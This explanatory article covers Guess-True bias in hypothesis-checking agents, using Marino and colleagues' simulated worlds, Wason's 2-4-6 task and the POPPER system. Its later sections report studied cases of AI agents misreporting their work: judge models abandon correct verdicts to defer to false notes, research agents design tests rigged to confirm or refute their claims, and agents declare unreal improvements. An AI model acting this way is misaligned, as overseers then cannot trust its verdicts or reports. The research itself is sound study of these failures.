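# Guess-True bias: how answering True by default inflates the measured accuracy of hypothesis-checking agents

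## What a hypothesis-checking agent does and how it is scored

A hypothesis-checking agent receives a statement, gathers evidence about it by acting or searching, and then answers True or False. Examples include a program that tests a claim about a gene against a database and a simulated character that flips a switch to see whether a door opens. Guess-True bias is the tendency of such an agent to answer True when its evidence does not settle the question. A biased agent does well on true statements, including those it never managed to test, and fails on false ones it could not refute, so its score on true statements overstates how well it checks.

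Marino, Szlam and colleagues (2020) raised the possibility of Guess-True bias in an appendix to *Empirically Verifying Hypotheses Using Reinforcement Learning*, while trying to explain lopsided results from agents they had trained in small simulated worlds. Those worlds are a good place to start because they are simple enough to work out what an agent could have known when it answered.

### The task and the four worlds

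Each episode (one run, ending with the agent's answer) puts the agent in a world whose rules it cannot see and gives it a sentence about those rules. The agent moves around, changes things, then stops and answers whether the sentence is true. In one example, the sentence is that crafting at the crafting table with a stick in hand makes a torch. The agent picks up the stick, goes to the table and crafts, and a torch appears, so the right answer is True. The same action might produce a pickaxe in another episode, so memorizing rules from earlier episodes doesn't help.

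The four worlds differ in what there is to find out:

- In ColorSwitch there are one or more colored switches and a door, and one switch, in one of its two positions, opens the door while the others do nothing.
- In Pushblock the agent can push a block around a five-by-five grid, and a door opens when the block is in one particular region: the top two rows, the bottom two, or the two columns at the left or right edge.
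- In Crafting, a simplified relative of the game Minecraft, items lie around the grid and one hidden recipe turns them into something new.
- Cartpole adapts a standard control problem, balancing a pole on a moving cart, by adding colored zones where gravity changes or a wind blows; typically one zone has an effect and another is a decoy.

Many of the sentences have three parts: a pre-condition (you are at the crafting table and have a stick), an action sequence (you craft) and a post-condition (a torch appears). Marino and colleagues call these triplets. Other sentences don't divide as cleanly into these parts. Some contain negations, and some are claims that two things are unrelated, for instance that the door is independent of the blue switch.

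The reward is +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for every other action. The agent has to answer True or False, even when its evidence fits both. If the hypothesis has probability p of being true given the evidence, answering True earns p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 on average, and answering False earns 1 − 2p. At p = ½ both are zero, so neither answer has a higher expected reward.

### Where the hypotheses come from

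The designers wanted true and false hypotheses to turn up equally often, and they wanted the opening view of the world to contain no clue about which kind the agent had received. Their program sets up each episode in five steps:

1. It draws a true hypothesis at random.
2. It draws a false hypothesis at random.
3. It builds the rules of the world from the true hypothesis.
4. It places the agent in the world, along with the items that either hypothesis mentions.
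5. It picks one of the two hypotheses at random and shows that one to the agent.

Say the true hypothesis is about a green switch and the false one about a blue switch. The world then contains both switches, and only the green one works. Because the program picks the visible hypothesis last, the agent sees the same two switches whichever sentence it gets. (Some of the harder sentences are true but leave part of the rules open. For these the program draws a further, consistent hypothesis to fill the gap.)

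As a check, Marino and colleagues ran a version of the agent that stopped immediately and answered from its first observation. It failed, as it should have if that observation didn't reveal the answer.

The coin toss in step 5 fixes the base rate, the share of hypotheses that are true, at one half. An agent that always answers True is therefore right in half of its episodes and earns an average reward of zero, the same as one that guesses at random. The design does not prevent an agent from answering correctly when its evidence is clear and defaulting to True otherwise.

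### The two trained parts

The agent consists of two neural networks, a policy and a predictor. The policy chooses the actions, which determine what evidence is available, and ends the episode with a "stop" action. The predictor then outputs True or False based only on the hypothesis and the last five observations.

A wrong answer can come from either the policy or the predictor. The policy may have stopped without collecting enough evidence to settle whether the hypothesis is true, or the predictor may have misread evidence that was sufficient.

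Training both networks from scratch with the reward alone didn't work. Training the predictor directly on the correct answers didn't help much either, as the agents stayed at chance level in three worlds and reached about 60% in Cartpole. The predictor can't learn what a decisive experiment looks like if the policy never performs one, and the policy can't learn which experiments are worth performing while the predictor's answers are no better than guesses. Two further experiments in Crafting support this explanation. The policy learned quickly when Marino and colleagues supplied a perfect predictor, and the predictor learned quickly when they supplied observations that always settled the question.

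To get around this, they first trained the policy on a simpler goal. During this pretraining, the agent earns a reward if it stops shortly after changing whether the pre-condition holds or, in the fuller version, after changing both the pre-condition and the post-condition. The agent needs no correct answers for this, since it only has to learn to act on the things the hypothesis mentions. The theory is that a predictor that observes these changes can then work out whether the hypothesis is true.

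After pretraining the agents come in two kinds, and the distinction returns whenever their results do:

- For the *fixed* agents, the researchers froze the policy and trained only the predictor. The way a fixed agent gathers evidence therefore never responds to whether its answers are right.
- For the *finetuned* agents, they went on training the policy as well, now with the +1 and −1 reward for answers.

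Both kinds trained first on triplets, then on an even mixture of triplets and other sentences. Between the two stages, the researchers discarded every run that had not reached 90% accuracy on triplets. The published averages therefore include only the runs that passed this threshold, and someone repeating the training once should expect a worse result.

### The headline accuracies

Marino and colleagues reported these average accuracies at the end of training:

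| World | Agent | Overall | Triplets | Other sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ColorSwitch | Fixed | 86.6% | 91.1% | 82.1% |
| ColorSwitch | Finetuned | 77.5% | 79.7% | 75.4% |
| Pushblock | Fixed | 86.9% | 87.9% | 85.9% |
| Pushblock | Finetuned | 85.6% | 86.3% | 84.8% |
| Crafting | Fixed | 77.3% | 92.8% | 61.8% |
| Crafting | Finetuned | 90.7% | 98.4% | 83.0% |
| Cartpole | Fixed | 84.2% | 92.0% | 76.3% |
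| Cartpole | Finetuned | 92.5% | 93.4% | 91.6% |

These are good scores compared with the 50% expected by chance. Finetuning helped a great deal in Crafting, where the fixed agent scored 61.8% on sentences outside the triplet form, and it also helped in Cartpole. It hurt accuracy in ColorSwitch, where the best finetuned run reached 83.5%, compared with 90.5% for the best fixed run. The researchers attribute this to instability, in which a temporarily worse policy gives the predictor worse evidence to learn from, and the predictor's errors feed back into the policy.

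The agents of 2020 were small networks that had no knowledge beyond their grid or their cart. Language models now do the same kind of job. In a prompt from *Safe, Persistent, and Evolving Agent Harness for Understanding Partially Observable Worlds* (2026), an agent receives a hypothesis about a hidden rule and acts in a fresh copy of a simulated world called DiscoveryWorld until it accepts or rejects the hypothesis. It may also revise the hypothesis and test the new version instead. Miao, Mu and colleagues (2026), in *Fisher-R1*, give their agent a scientific question and a dataset rather than a simulated world. The agent writes and runs its own statistical analysis, then decides whether to reject the null hypothesis, the assumption that there is no effect. They score the decision against a hidden answer key on 425 tasks.

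*EvoBelief* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) uses hypotheses of nearly the same three-part form as the triplets, but a test of one can end as supported, counterexampled or inconclusive. A test is inconclusive if the required condition never came about, or if the outcome was missing or ambiguous. It then counts neither for nor against the hypothesis, which stays pending until a later test. The 2020 agents had to answer True or False even when the evidence was inconclusive, and those answers counted toward their accuracy like any others.

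### Counting answers against the truth

An overall accuracy mixes two quite different achievements, confirming what is true and refuting what is false. To separate them one needs a table with two rows for the agent's answers and two columns for the truth. Here is an invented agent after 200 episodes:

| | Hypothesis is true | Hypothesis is false |
|---|---|---|
| Agent answers True | 90 | 30 |
| Agent answers False | 10 | 70 |
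| Total | 100 | 100 |

The agent is right in 90 + 70 = 160 of the 200 episodes, so its overall accuracy is 80%. We can calculate four other quantities from the same counts.

*True-case accuracy* is the share of true hypotheses that the agent calls True: 90 out of 100, or 90%.

*False-case accuracy* is the share of false hypotheses that the agent calls False: 70 out of 100, or 70%.

The *false-alarm rate* is the share of false hypotheses that the agent calls True. Here it is 30 out of 100, or 30%. It always equals one minus the false-case accuracy.

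The *base rate* is the share of all hypotheses that are true: 100 out of 200, or one half.

Let a and b be the counts in the top row and c and d the counts in the row below, as in *From blue November to broader diagnosis*, an article on medical tests. True-case accuracy is a/(a + c), false-case accuracy is d/(b + d), the false-alarm rate is b/(b + d), and the base rate is (a + c)/(a + b + c + d).

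True-case accuracy is the share of true hypotheses that the agent recognized. It is easy to confuse with the share of the agent's True answers that were right, which here is 90 out of 120, or 75%. In medicine, true-case accuracy is called sensitivity, false-case accuracy is called specificity, and the 75% is called positive predictive value. According to *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research*, statisticians generally treat sensitivity and specificity as stable for a given test, whereas predictive values shift with how common the disease is. For the same reason, true-case and false-case accuracy are better measures for describing an agent. If the test set held more true hypotheses of the same difficulty, the agent's True answers would be right more often without any change in how it checks.

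*Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes POPPER, a system in which language-model agents run a series of statistical tests on a hypothesis and output 1 for "validated" or 0 for "unvalidated". The false-alarm rate corresponds to POPPER's Type-I error rate, the probability of a 1 when there is no real effect. True-case accuracy corresponds to its power, the probability of a 1 when the effect is real. Huang and colleagues cap the Type-I error rate before they try to raise power, because they consider more power worth having only if false validations stay under control. If the tests run out before the evidence reaches a preset threshold, POPPER leaves the hypothesis unvalidated, whereas an agent with Guess-True bias answers True by default.

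When half the hypotheses are true, overall accuracy is the average of the agent's accuracy on true hypotheses and its accuracy on false ones, which is called balanced accuracy. The average doesn't show how accurate the agent is on each kind. An agent that gets 70% of the true hypotheses and 90% of the false ones right scores 80%, and so does one that gets 80% of each. An agent that scores 86.9% in Pushblock could be equally good at confirming and refuting, or it could rarely miss a true hypothesis but accept many false ones.

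Marino and colleagues broke their results down by whether the hypothesis was true or false. They reported that in most of the four worlds, false hypotheses were harder to identify than true ones. The agents saw both kinds equally often, so the base rate can't explain the difference. Either false hypotheses are harder to test, or the agents tended to answer True when their tests were inconclusive.

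## How an agent comes to guess True: the block against the wall

In their appendix, Marino and colleagues report separate scores for true and false hypotheses. They ran the trained agents on at least 1,000 hypotheses of each kind in each world and averaged the results over training runs. The last two columns below compare the average of the two scores with the headline accuracy.

| World | Agent | True-case accuracy | False-case accuracy | Average of the two | Headline accuracy |
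|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ColorSwitch | Fixed | 94.2% | 78.9% | 86.5% | 86.6% |
| ColorSwitch | Finetuned | 83.5% | 72.1% | 77.8% | 77.5% |
| Pushblock | Fixed | 96.9% | 76.1% | 86.5% | 86.9% |
| Pushblock | Finetuned | 95.9% | 74.6% | 85.3% | 85.6% |
| Crafting | Fixed | 81.9% | 73.1% | 77.5% | 77.3% |
| Crafting | Finetuned | 89.8% | 91.4% | 90.6% | 90.7% |
| Cartpole | Fixed | 87.6% | 82.2% | 84.9% | 84.2% |
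| Cartpole | Finetuned | 89.5% | 85.1% | 87.3% | 92.5% |

Half the hypotheses were true, so the average of an agent's accuracy on true and false hypotheses should be close to its headline accuracy. The two figures are within 0.7 points of each other except for the finetuned Cartpole agents, where the average is about 87% and the headline is 92.5%. The paper doesn't explain the difference. Its other breakdowns for those agents agree with the lower figure. For example, the headline accuracy on triplets is 93.4%, but no single triplet wording scores above 90.3%. The appendix and headline figures probably come from different sets of runs, so the finetuned Cartpole split is less reliable than the others.

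Pushblock has the widest gap, at about 21 points for both kinds of agent. With 1,000 trials of each kind, the standard error of that gap is about 1.5 points, so chance can't explain it. The finetuned Crafting agents are the only ones that did better on false hypotheses. Their lead of 1.6 points is not much larger than its standard error of 1.3, so it's safer to say that the gap closed in Crafting than that it reversed.

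Even so, a policy that gathered the right evidence could identify most of the false hypotheses in Crafting. The fixed agents there had a gap of nearly nine points between true-case and false-case accuracy. When the policy kept learning from the reward, true-case accuracy rose by 8 points and false-case accuracy by 18.

### Seeing a change and seeing none

Marino and colleagues offer two explanations for the gap. One is that confirming a hypothesis is easier than refuting one. Suppose the hypothesis is that turning on the green switch opens the door. If it's true, the agent does what the hypothesis describes and the door visibly opens. If it's false, the predictor has to infer from a series of observations that the agent tested it properly and nothing happened.

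An agent can sometimes also refute a hypothesis by producing a visible change. If the door opens when the agent flips the blue switch and leaves the green one alone, the green switch isn't the one that controls it. The fuller version of the pretraining reward encourages this because it also rewards changing the post-condition. But the predictor receives only the last five observations, and a second test often doesn't fit in that window. In Crafting, the agent usually needs more than five steps to complete the working recipe after trying the one in the hypothesis. In Cartpole, it can fit both tests in when the two colored zones are next to each other, by entering the named zone, finding no effect and moving to the other. In ColorSwitch, Marino and colleagues got better results from rewarding only a change in the pre-condition, so those agents learned to flip the named switch and got no pretraining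 reward for finding the one that works.

Language models have had similar difficulty noticing what is absent. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) gave 14 models an original document and a copy with about a tenth of its lines or numbers deleted, and asked what was missing. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, averaged 71.2% on F1, which combines the share of missing items a model lists with the share of its listed items that are actually missing. Three of the models were also tested on documents with foreign lines inserted instead. All three scored around 99.5% on poems and at least 86.2% on code changes, and the paper reports an average drop of 56.9% from insertions to deletions. Marking each gap with a placeholder raised scores by 35.7% on average.

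Fu and colleagues suspect that the cause is the attention mechanism of the transformer, the network design behind these models. Attention works by looking up items in the input, and a deleted line leaves no item to look up. The models had to list the missing lines, so a habit of answering True can't have produced the difference. The result comes from early 2025 models, though, and only partly carries over to the simulated worlds. The predictor there is also a transformer, but a door that stays shut still appears in every observation as a shut door. The predictor has to connect that shut door with a completed test.

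Some of the ColorSwitch results are hard to explain by visibility alone. The claim that a given switch is what controls the door contradicts the claim that the door is independent of that switch, and flipping the switch and watching the door settles both. Yet the fixed agents scored 86.6% on claims of control and 97.7% on claims of independence. If true and false claims of independence came up equally often, the agents must have scored at least 95.4% on each, so they were very good at answering True when such a claim was correct.

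An agent that answers True unless it sees clear evidence against the sentence would produce this pattern. When nothing changes, True is the right answer to a claim of independence but the wrong answer to a claim of control. The comparison is only suggestive, because the agents learned some wordings much better than others. Outside the triplets, the fixed agents' scores in ColorSwitch ranged from 72.9% to 97.7% depending on the sentence form. Claims of independence also had no such advantage in Pushblock, where they scored about 84% to 85%, slightly below the triplets.

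### The stuck block

Marino and colleagues' other explanation is Guess-True bias. They looked at how the Pushblock agents behaved and found a situation in which it occurs.

The agent moves the block by pushing it. To push the block away from the left wall, the agent would have to stand between the block and the wall, where there is no room. It can still slide the block up and down along the wall. Suppose the hypothesis is that the door opens when the block is on the right. The agent can't put the block there, so it can't test the claim directly. This is one reason Marino and colleagues say some Pushblock worlds are not solvable.

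The agent can test two of the alternatives, however. It pushes the block into the top two rows and then into the bottom two. If the door opens either time, the hypothesis is false, because only one region opens the door. If the door stays shut both times, two of the three alternatives to "right" are ruled out, and the agent answers True. Marino and colleagues point out that this does better than a random guess, since the hypothesis is by then more likely to be true than false. However, the agent always fails in the less likely cases where the hypothesis is false, as they also note.

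The paper doesn't put numbers on these odds, but the setup of the task is enough to work them out. The hypothesis has a prior probability of ½. Assume that, if it is false, the real rule is equally likely to be any of the other three positions, which gives each of them a probability of ⅙. When the agent tries a position and the door stays shut, that position's probability drops to zero. Bayes' rule then rescales the remaining probabilities so that they add up to one. If the agent has excluded k of the three alternatives, the probability that the hypothesis is true is

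½ ÷ (½ + (3 − k)/6) = 3/(6 − k).

| Alternatives excluded (k) | Probability that the hypothesis is true |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 1 |

With the block stuck on the left and the door shut at the top and bottom, k is 2, and the odds are three to one that the hypothesis is true. The case is still undecided because "left" remains possible, but the evidence now favors True.

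Consider many such episodes, half with a true hypothesis and half with a false one. When the hypothesis is true, both tests always fail and the agent has to guess. When it is false, one of the tests opens the door in two episodes out of three, and the agent correctly answers False. In the third it has to guess again. The results depend on what it does when both tests fail:

| Answer when both tests fail | True-case accuracy | False-case accuracy | Overall accuracy | Average reward |
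|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always True | 100% | 67% | 83% | +0.67 |
| True three times in four | 75% | 75% | 75% | +0.50 |
| Coin toss | 50% | 83% | 67% | +0.33 |
| Always False | 0% | 100% | 50% | 0 |

All four agents gather the same evidence and read it equally well, yet their accuracy on true hypotheses ranges from 0% to 100%. The agent that matches its answers to the odds is equally accurate on true and false hypotheses, but it loses 8 points of overall accuracy by doing so.

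The prior of one half gives the position named in the hypothesis as much weight as the other three put together. If the program had instead named one of the four positions at random, only a quarter of the hypotheses would be true. After two exclusions, "right" and "left" would then be equally likely, and neither answer would have a higher expected reward. Marino and colleagues split the hypotheses evenly between true and false to make the test fair, but that split also makes True the better guess.

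### What a shut door at the wall would prove

The calculation assumes that the agent has not ruled out the position where the block is stuck. Marino and colleagues don't state this assumption, and it isn't obvious that it should hold. A block against the left wall is already in the left region, so if "left" were the real rule, the door should be open whenever the block is there. An agent that considered a shut door would have ruled out all three alternatives after its two tests, and could answer True with certainty. If the door were open with the block halfway down the left wall, the agent could be certain that the answer was False.

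By this reasoning, an agent that remembered everything it saw would never have to guess about a block it could slide along a wall. Marino and colleagues say only that the hypothesis is more likely true than not, which fits odds of three to one but not certainty. The agents may never have learned to use the clue, or the explanation in the appendix may be simplified.

A corner produces the same odds without the assumption. Once the agent has pushed the block into the top-left corner, it can't get behind the block to push it out. If the door is shut, the rule isn't "top" or "left", so it must be "bottom" or "right". A hypothesis that names one of these two has a probability of 0.75, and the agent can't learn more.

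The stuck block probably accounts for only part of the Pushblock gap. By the figures above, an agent that guesses True gets 67% of the false hypotheses right in stuck-block episodes. For stuck blocks alone to explain the fixed agents' 76.1% accuracy on false hypotheses, about 72% of the episodes with a false hypothesis would have to involve one. That seems high, because a block against a wall is a problem only if the hypothesis names the opposite side (or if the block is in a corner). The paper doesn't report how many such episodes there were. Some of the remaining errors could come from the predictor failing to notice that nothing changed, and others from the agent not running tests it could have run.

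### Why training favors the guess

In Marino and colleagues' agents, the predictor gives the answer, although the researchers describe guessing True as something the agent's policy might do. The predictor learns directly from the correct answers and outputs a number between 0 and 1, which the system turns into True or False. Networks of this kind usually learn by minimizing cross-entropy. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) note in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that earlier work has shown that this leads to calibration. If a calibrated predictor outputs 0.75 for a large group of hypotheses, about 75% of them are true.

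Converting calibrated probabilities to one-word answers loses the calibration. A predictor that had learned the odds in the stuck-block case would output about 0.75 every time, and a cutoff at one half would turn every output into True. The agent would answer True in 100% of these cases, although only 75% of the hypotheses were true. This can happen in the fixed agents too, even though their policy never learns from the reward for answers.

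The reward also encourages the finetuned agents to answer True. When the hypothesis has a 0.75 probability of being true, answering True earns 0.5 on average and answering False loses 0.5. Because both kinds of error carry the same penalty, the agent does best by choosing the more likely answer, even if it is only slightly more likely. With only one alternative excluded, the probability is 0.60 and True still earns 0.2 on average. When the agent has excluded nothing, neither answer earns more on average, so a habit of answering True would need another cause.

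Kalai and colleagues analyze the same incentive in tests of language models. If a right answer scores +1 and a wrong one −1, guessing has a positive expected score whenever the chance of being right is above 50%. A hypothesis-checking agent has only two possible answers, so one of them always has at least an even chance of being right. Even if the agent could decline to answer for a reward of zero, it would do better on average to guess True with the stuck block, unless the penalty for a wrong answer were more than three points.

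Most tests of language models encourage guessing even more strongly, because they give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues prove that declining to answer is never the best choice under such a scheme, whatever the model believes. In their example from SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered nearly all of them and got more than three quarters wrong. Its accuracy was still slightly higher than that of GPT-5-mini, which made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer.

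They add that developers also use such scores to choose between models, data and training methods, so selection as well as training can introduce a preference for guessing. Marino and colleagues selected in this way when they discarded runs below 90% accuracy on triplets. A Pushblock run that answered False when stuck would have had lower overall accuracy than one that answered True, so it would have been less likely to be kept.

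The reward gives the finetuned agents a reason to avoid undecided cases. A correct answer based on conclusive evidence earns a full point, whereas guessing True when the block is stuck earns half a point on average. An agent could gain by keeping the block away from the walls until it has tested the position in the hypothesis. The Pushblock results show no sign that finetuning taught the agents to do this, as the gap was 20.8 points for the fixed agents and 21.3 for the finetuned ones. If the block starts against the wrong wall, the agent can't avoid an undecided case.

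More episodes of the same kind wouldn't raise the 67% false-case accuracy either. They would only make the estimate more precise, and further training would only reinforce guessing True, since True is the better guess. Repeating the check and taking a majority vote doesn't help. If an agent made independent errors and got any false hypothesis right two times out of three, the majority of five attempts would be right 79% of the time. An agent that guesses True with the stuck block also gets about 67% of false hypotheses right, but it always misses the same ones. If the rule is "left" and the agent can't tell, it will answer True on all five attempts, and the majority will be wrong too. To do better, it needs different evidence, for example from another start in the same world with the block away from the wall.

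## How the choice of tests leaves false hypotheses unrefuted

An agent whose block is stuck against a wall can't run the test that would settle its hypothesis. Most agents have more freedom, but they can still leave a case undecided if they only run tests that a false hypothesis would also pass. A default answer matters only in undecided cases, so the choice of tests affects how much harm answering True by default can do.

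### The 2-4-6 task

In 1960 the psychologist Peter Wason told 29 people that the numbers 2-4-6 fitted a hidden rule and asked them to find it. They proposed other sets of three numbers, and he told them whether each set fitted. They could announce a rule whenever they liked, and a wrong announcement didn't end the session. The hidden rule was "any three numbers in increasing order".

Suppose a participant guesses that the rule is "even numbers rising by two" and tests 8-10-12. The answer is Yes if the guess is right, but it is also Yes if the rule is "any rising numbers", so it doesn't help the participant choose between the two rules.

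Bayes' rule gives the same result. An answer multiplies the odds between two rules by the ratio of its probabilities under each. Both rules here give Yes a probability of 1, so the ratio is 1 and the odds don't change. Testing 20-22-24 and 100-102-104 doesn't change them either, although the participant has now heard Yes three times.

| Test | Answer if the rule is "even numbers rising by two" | Answer if the rule is "any rising numbers" | Separates the two rules? |
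|---|---|---|---|
| 8-10-12 | Yes | Yes | No |
| 6-4-2 | No | No | No |
| 1-2-3 | No | Yes | Yes |

Breaking the guess isn't enough, as 6-4-2 shows. A useful test has to give different answers under the two rules.

A hypothesis-checking agent may be given the statement "the rule is even numbers rising by two". If it only runs tests like 8-10-12, it can't rule out "any rising numbers", however many it runs. An agent with Guess-True bias then answers True, which is wrong whenever the real rule is "any rising numbers".

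Wason had participants write down their reason for each test, so he could count how many tests were incompatible with their current guess (like 1-2-3) and how many were compatible (like 8-10-12). According to *Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026), the six participants who got the rule right at their first announcement had averaged 1.79 incompatible tests for each compatible one. Those whose first announcement was wrong had averaged 0.24. Of the 29 participants, 21 eventually found the rule.

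### When a confirming test can refute

Psychologists took results like Wason's as evidence of confirmation bias, a tendency to seek support for what one already believes. Klayman and Ha (1987), in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, argued that much of this behavior is better described as a "positive test strategy", which means testing cases that one expects to have the property in question. Such a test can refute a guess if the true rule is narrower than the guess.

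For example, suppose the guess is still "even numbers rising by two", but the rule also requires all the numbers to be below ten. The answer to 8-10-12 is now No, which refutes the guess. Incompatible tests can't refute it, because any set that breaks the guess also breaks the narrower rule, so the answer is No whether or not the guess is right.

| True rule | Compared with the guess | Can a compatible test refute the guess? | Can an incompatible test refute it? |
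|---|---|---|---|
| Any rising numbers | Broader | No | Yes, with 1-2-3 |
| Even numbers rising by two, all below ten | Narrower | Yes, with 8-10-12 | No |
| Any rising numbers below ten | Overlapping | Yes, with 8-10-12 | Yes, with 1-2-3 |

A compatible test, which does what the hypothesis describes, is often a sensible choice. In the simulated worlds of 2020, an agent can flip the green switch to see whether it opens the door, and if the door stays shut, the claim is false. But compatible tests don't reveal when a hypothesis is too narrow. An agent that gives a drug only to women over sixty may conclude that it works in that group and miss that it works in everyone.

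### Language models on the same task

Jhaveri and colleagues adapted Wason's task for language models. Each episode starts with three whole numbers that fit a hidden rule. The model states its guess at the rule, proposes another set of numbers and learns whether it fits, and it repeats this for up to 45 turns. A language model generated the hidden rules in groups of four, and the researchers replaced one rule in each group with a human-derived one from earlier work. They chose opening numbers that fit all four rules in a group, so that the model couldn't identify the hidden rule from those numbers alone. For example, −9, 55 and −71 are all odd, have their largest number in the middle, mix positive and negative, and include a multiple of three. Any one of these could be the hidden rule. Four groups of four rules, with five sets of opening numbers for each group, gave 80 test episodes.

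The researchers counted an episode as a success if the model stated the right rule at any point. They also calculated the ratio of incompatible to compatible tests, as Wason had. They report results for eleven models, including three Qwen3 models that they tested both with and without reasoning mode, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers.

All eleven favored compatible tests, with ratios from 0.14 to 0.72. Success ranged from 6% to 73% with the plain prompt, and Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 78% with prompts designed to reduce confirmation bias. One of these prompts, Think-in-Opposites, tells the model to pick a property of its last test and build a new set with the opposite property. Some of the results were:

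| Model | Success, plain prompt | Ratio, plain prompt | Success, opposites prompt | Ratio, opposites prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 6% | 0.35 | 6% | 0.30 |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning | 21% | 0.15 | 36% | 0.35 |
| Qwen3-14B | 23% | 0.72 | 29% | 0.90 |
| Qwen3-14B, reasoning | 34% | 0.19 | 48% | 0.26 |
| Qwen3-32B | 33% | 0.50 | 36% | 0.63 |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning | 41% | 0.14 | 61% | 0.54 |
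| QwQ-32B, reasoning | 50% | 0.36 | 59% | 0.37 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, reasoning | 73% | 0.66 | 78% | 0.75 |

The other prompt, Dual-Goal, has the model look for two rules at once, one for the sets that fit and one for the sets that don't. Jhaveri and colleagues report that the prompts raised average success from 42% to 56%. Those averages match the results for the six models with reasoning mode, which averaged 55% with Think-in-Opposites and 57% with Dual-Goal. The five models without it averaged 19% with the plain prompt, 25% with Think-in-Opposites, but only 13% with Dual-Goal.

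Models with higher ratios tended to succeed more often, but the ratio can't fully explain their success. Turning on reasoning mode raised success in all three Qwen3 models while their ratios fell by more than half. The opposites prompt raised QwQ-32B's success by nine points but barely changed its ratio. The ratio doesn't distinguish a test like 1-2-3 from one like 6-4-2, so a model could do better with fewer incompatible tests if it chose them well. It could also succeed more often by making better guesses, since one correct guess in 45 turns counts as a success even if the model later abandons it.

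The researchers also trained models on tests that other models had proposed under the opposites prompt. After training on Qwen3-32B's tests, Qwen3-8B almost tripled its success rate and more than doubled its ratio when run without the prompt. This is better evidence that models can learn to choose tests, because the training examples were tests and not guesses at the rule. But some of the gain may come from the larger model's general ability.

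These models came up with their own hypotheses, whereas a hypothesis-checking agent is given one. They were also released in 2024 and 2025, so current models probably have higher success rates.

### Stopping early and trusting noisy results

A judge can also leave a case undecided by stopping too soon. Suppose an agent had to move 200 rows into a new database and lost five of them. If the judge looks up ten of the 200 rows at random and finds them intact, it has some evidence that the job succeeded, but it would get the same result 77% of the time with five rows missing. Counting the rows in the new database would settle the question.

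Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, found that some language models judging other agents' work stop checking early when they already have a verdict in mind. They had four models judge whether agents had completed their tasks. The judges could read the full record of each run, execute code, query databases and inspect files. Each judged the same runs with and without a false note, attributed to a domain expert, that contradicted the verdict it had reached on its own. The note overturned up to 40% of a judge's correct verdicts.

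In some of these cases, the judge searched less than it had without the note and stopped at the first sign that agreed with the note. This was more of a problem for the two open-weight judges, Qwen3-235B and GPT-OSS-120B. The two Claude judges usually investigated as before and reached the right conclusion, but then deferred to the note. This accounted for 67% of one Claude judge's harmful changes and 75% of the other's.

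Consistent with this account, open-weight judges were less likely to abandon a correct verdict when they took more turns, while the Claude judges were more likely to. The correlations are weak (0.12 to 0.27 in absolute value), and harder cases may have taken more turns. Still, they suggest that more checking helps mainly when the problem is stopping early.

Research agents also face noisy tests. In *Open-Endedness Bench*, Shi, Ji and colleagues (2026) compared agents' conclusions with the logged results of their experiments. They checked 310 experiments from eight runs of the nanoGPT speedrun, in which agents tried to train a small language model faster than the standing record, and 150 from Chip-Bench, in which agents tried to improve hardware designs. The table gives the share of experiments that really beat the best result so far in their run.

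| Agent's conclusion | Speedrun | Chip-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Improvement | 16% | 29% |
| No improvement | 1% | 20% |
| None stated | 3% | 31% |

The speedrun agents' conclusions were somewhat informative, since the experiments they called improvements were much more likely than the rest to be real improvements. On Chip-Bench, however, the experiments that agents called improvements did no better than those they drew no conclusion about.

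Shi and colleagues attribute the speedrun errors to noise. Running the same configuration twice changes the result by more than most changes to the configuration do, so a useless change has a good chance of looking like an improvement in a single run. An agent would need to run both versions repeatedly to tell the difference, but the agents often went ahead without knowing whether an improvement was real. In the speedrun, 194 of 324 follow-up experiments (60%) built on a false improvement.

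The 16% depends on how rare real improvements are, just as a medical test's predictive value depends on how rare the disease is, so it doesn't show how often the agents accepted a useless change. If 5% of changes helped, an agent that recognized 90% of those and rejected 75% of the useless ones would still be right in only 16% of its "improvement" verdicts.

### Tests that favor False

Some agents design tests whose results are almost certain in advance. In *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied 800 runs in which agents carried out research projects from the initial idea to the final report. In one run, an agent claimed that work combining three technologies was an emerging field, not an established one. It would have rejected this claim only if more than half of the papers it collected combined all three. Only about 0.67% did, so the claim would have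 passed even if the field were far better established. Fei and colleagues found hypotheses protected from refutation in this way in 44.6% of the runs. An AI judge assigned the labels. It agreed well with human experts overall on a sample of 50 runs, but the researchers don't report its accuracy for this fault.

Another agent chose a test that made refutation easy. It declared its hypothesis refuted because no model exceeded 85% accuracy on artificial slip data that the agent had generated. Accuracy had reached 100% on an earlier version of the data with larger slips, but the agent then made the slips small and the signal noisy. It called it plausible that its data might be harder than real data, then dismissed the possibility. Fei and colleagues class the case as confirmation bias, with "refuted" as the favored conclusion. A true hypothesis would also have failed this test, which is the opposite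 of the problem with 8-10-12.

False notes could also push the judges in Brown and colleagues' study towards a negative verdict. On four of the five datasets, notes claiming that a run had failed overturned more correct verdicts than notes claiming that it had succeeded. Poor tests leave a case undecided or make it look settled when it isn't, but they don't determine which answer the agent will favor.

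### POPPER reverses the default

POPPER, the system from Huang and colleagues, accepts a hypothesis only if it finds enough evidence against its negation. Suppose the hypothesis is that the gene ZAP70 regulates the production of interleukin-2, a signaling protein in the immune system. Its negation, the null hypothesis, is that the gene does not. POPPER then works as follows:

1. A language-model agent proposes an effect that should be absent if the null hypothesis is true, such as a correlation between the gene's activity and that of related genes. It sees the names of the tables and columns in the database but not the data.
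2. Another model checks that the null hypothesis really does imply the absence of that effect, and discards the test if the link is weak.
3. A second agent writes and runs the analysis and reports a p-value, the probability of a result at least this extreme if the effect is absent.
4. The system converts the p-value into an e-value, which measures evidence against the null hypothesis, and multiplies it into a running total.
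5. If the total reaches 1/α, where α is the error rate the user is willing to accept, POPPER accepts the hypothesis. Otherwise it tries another test, until it reaches a preset limit.

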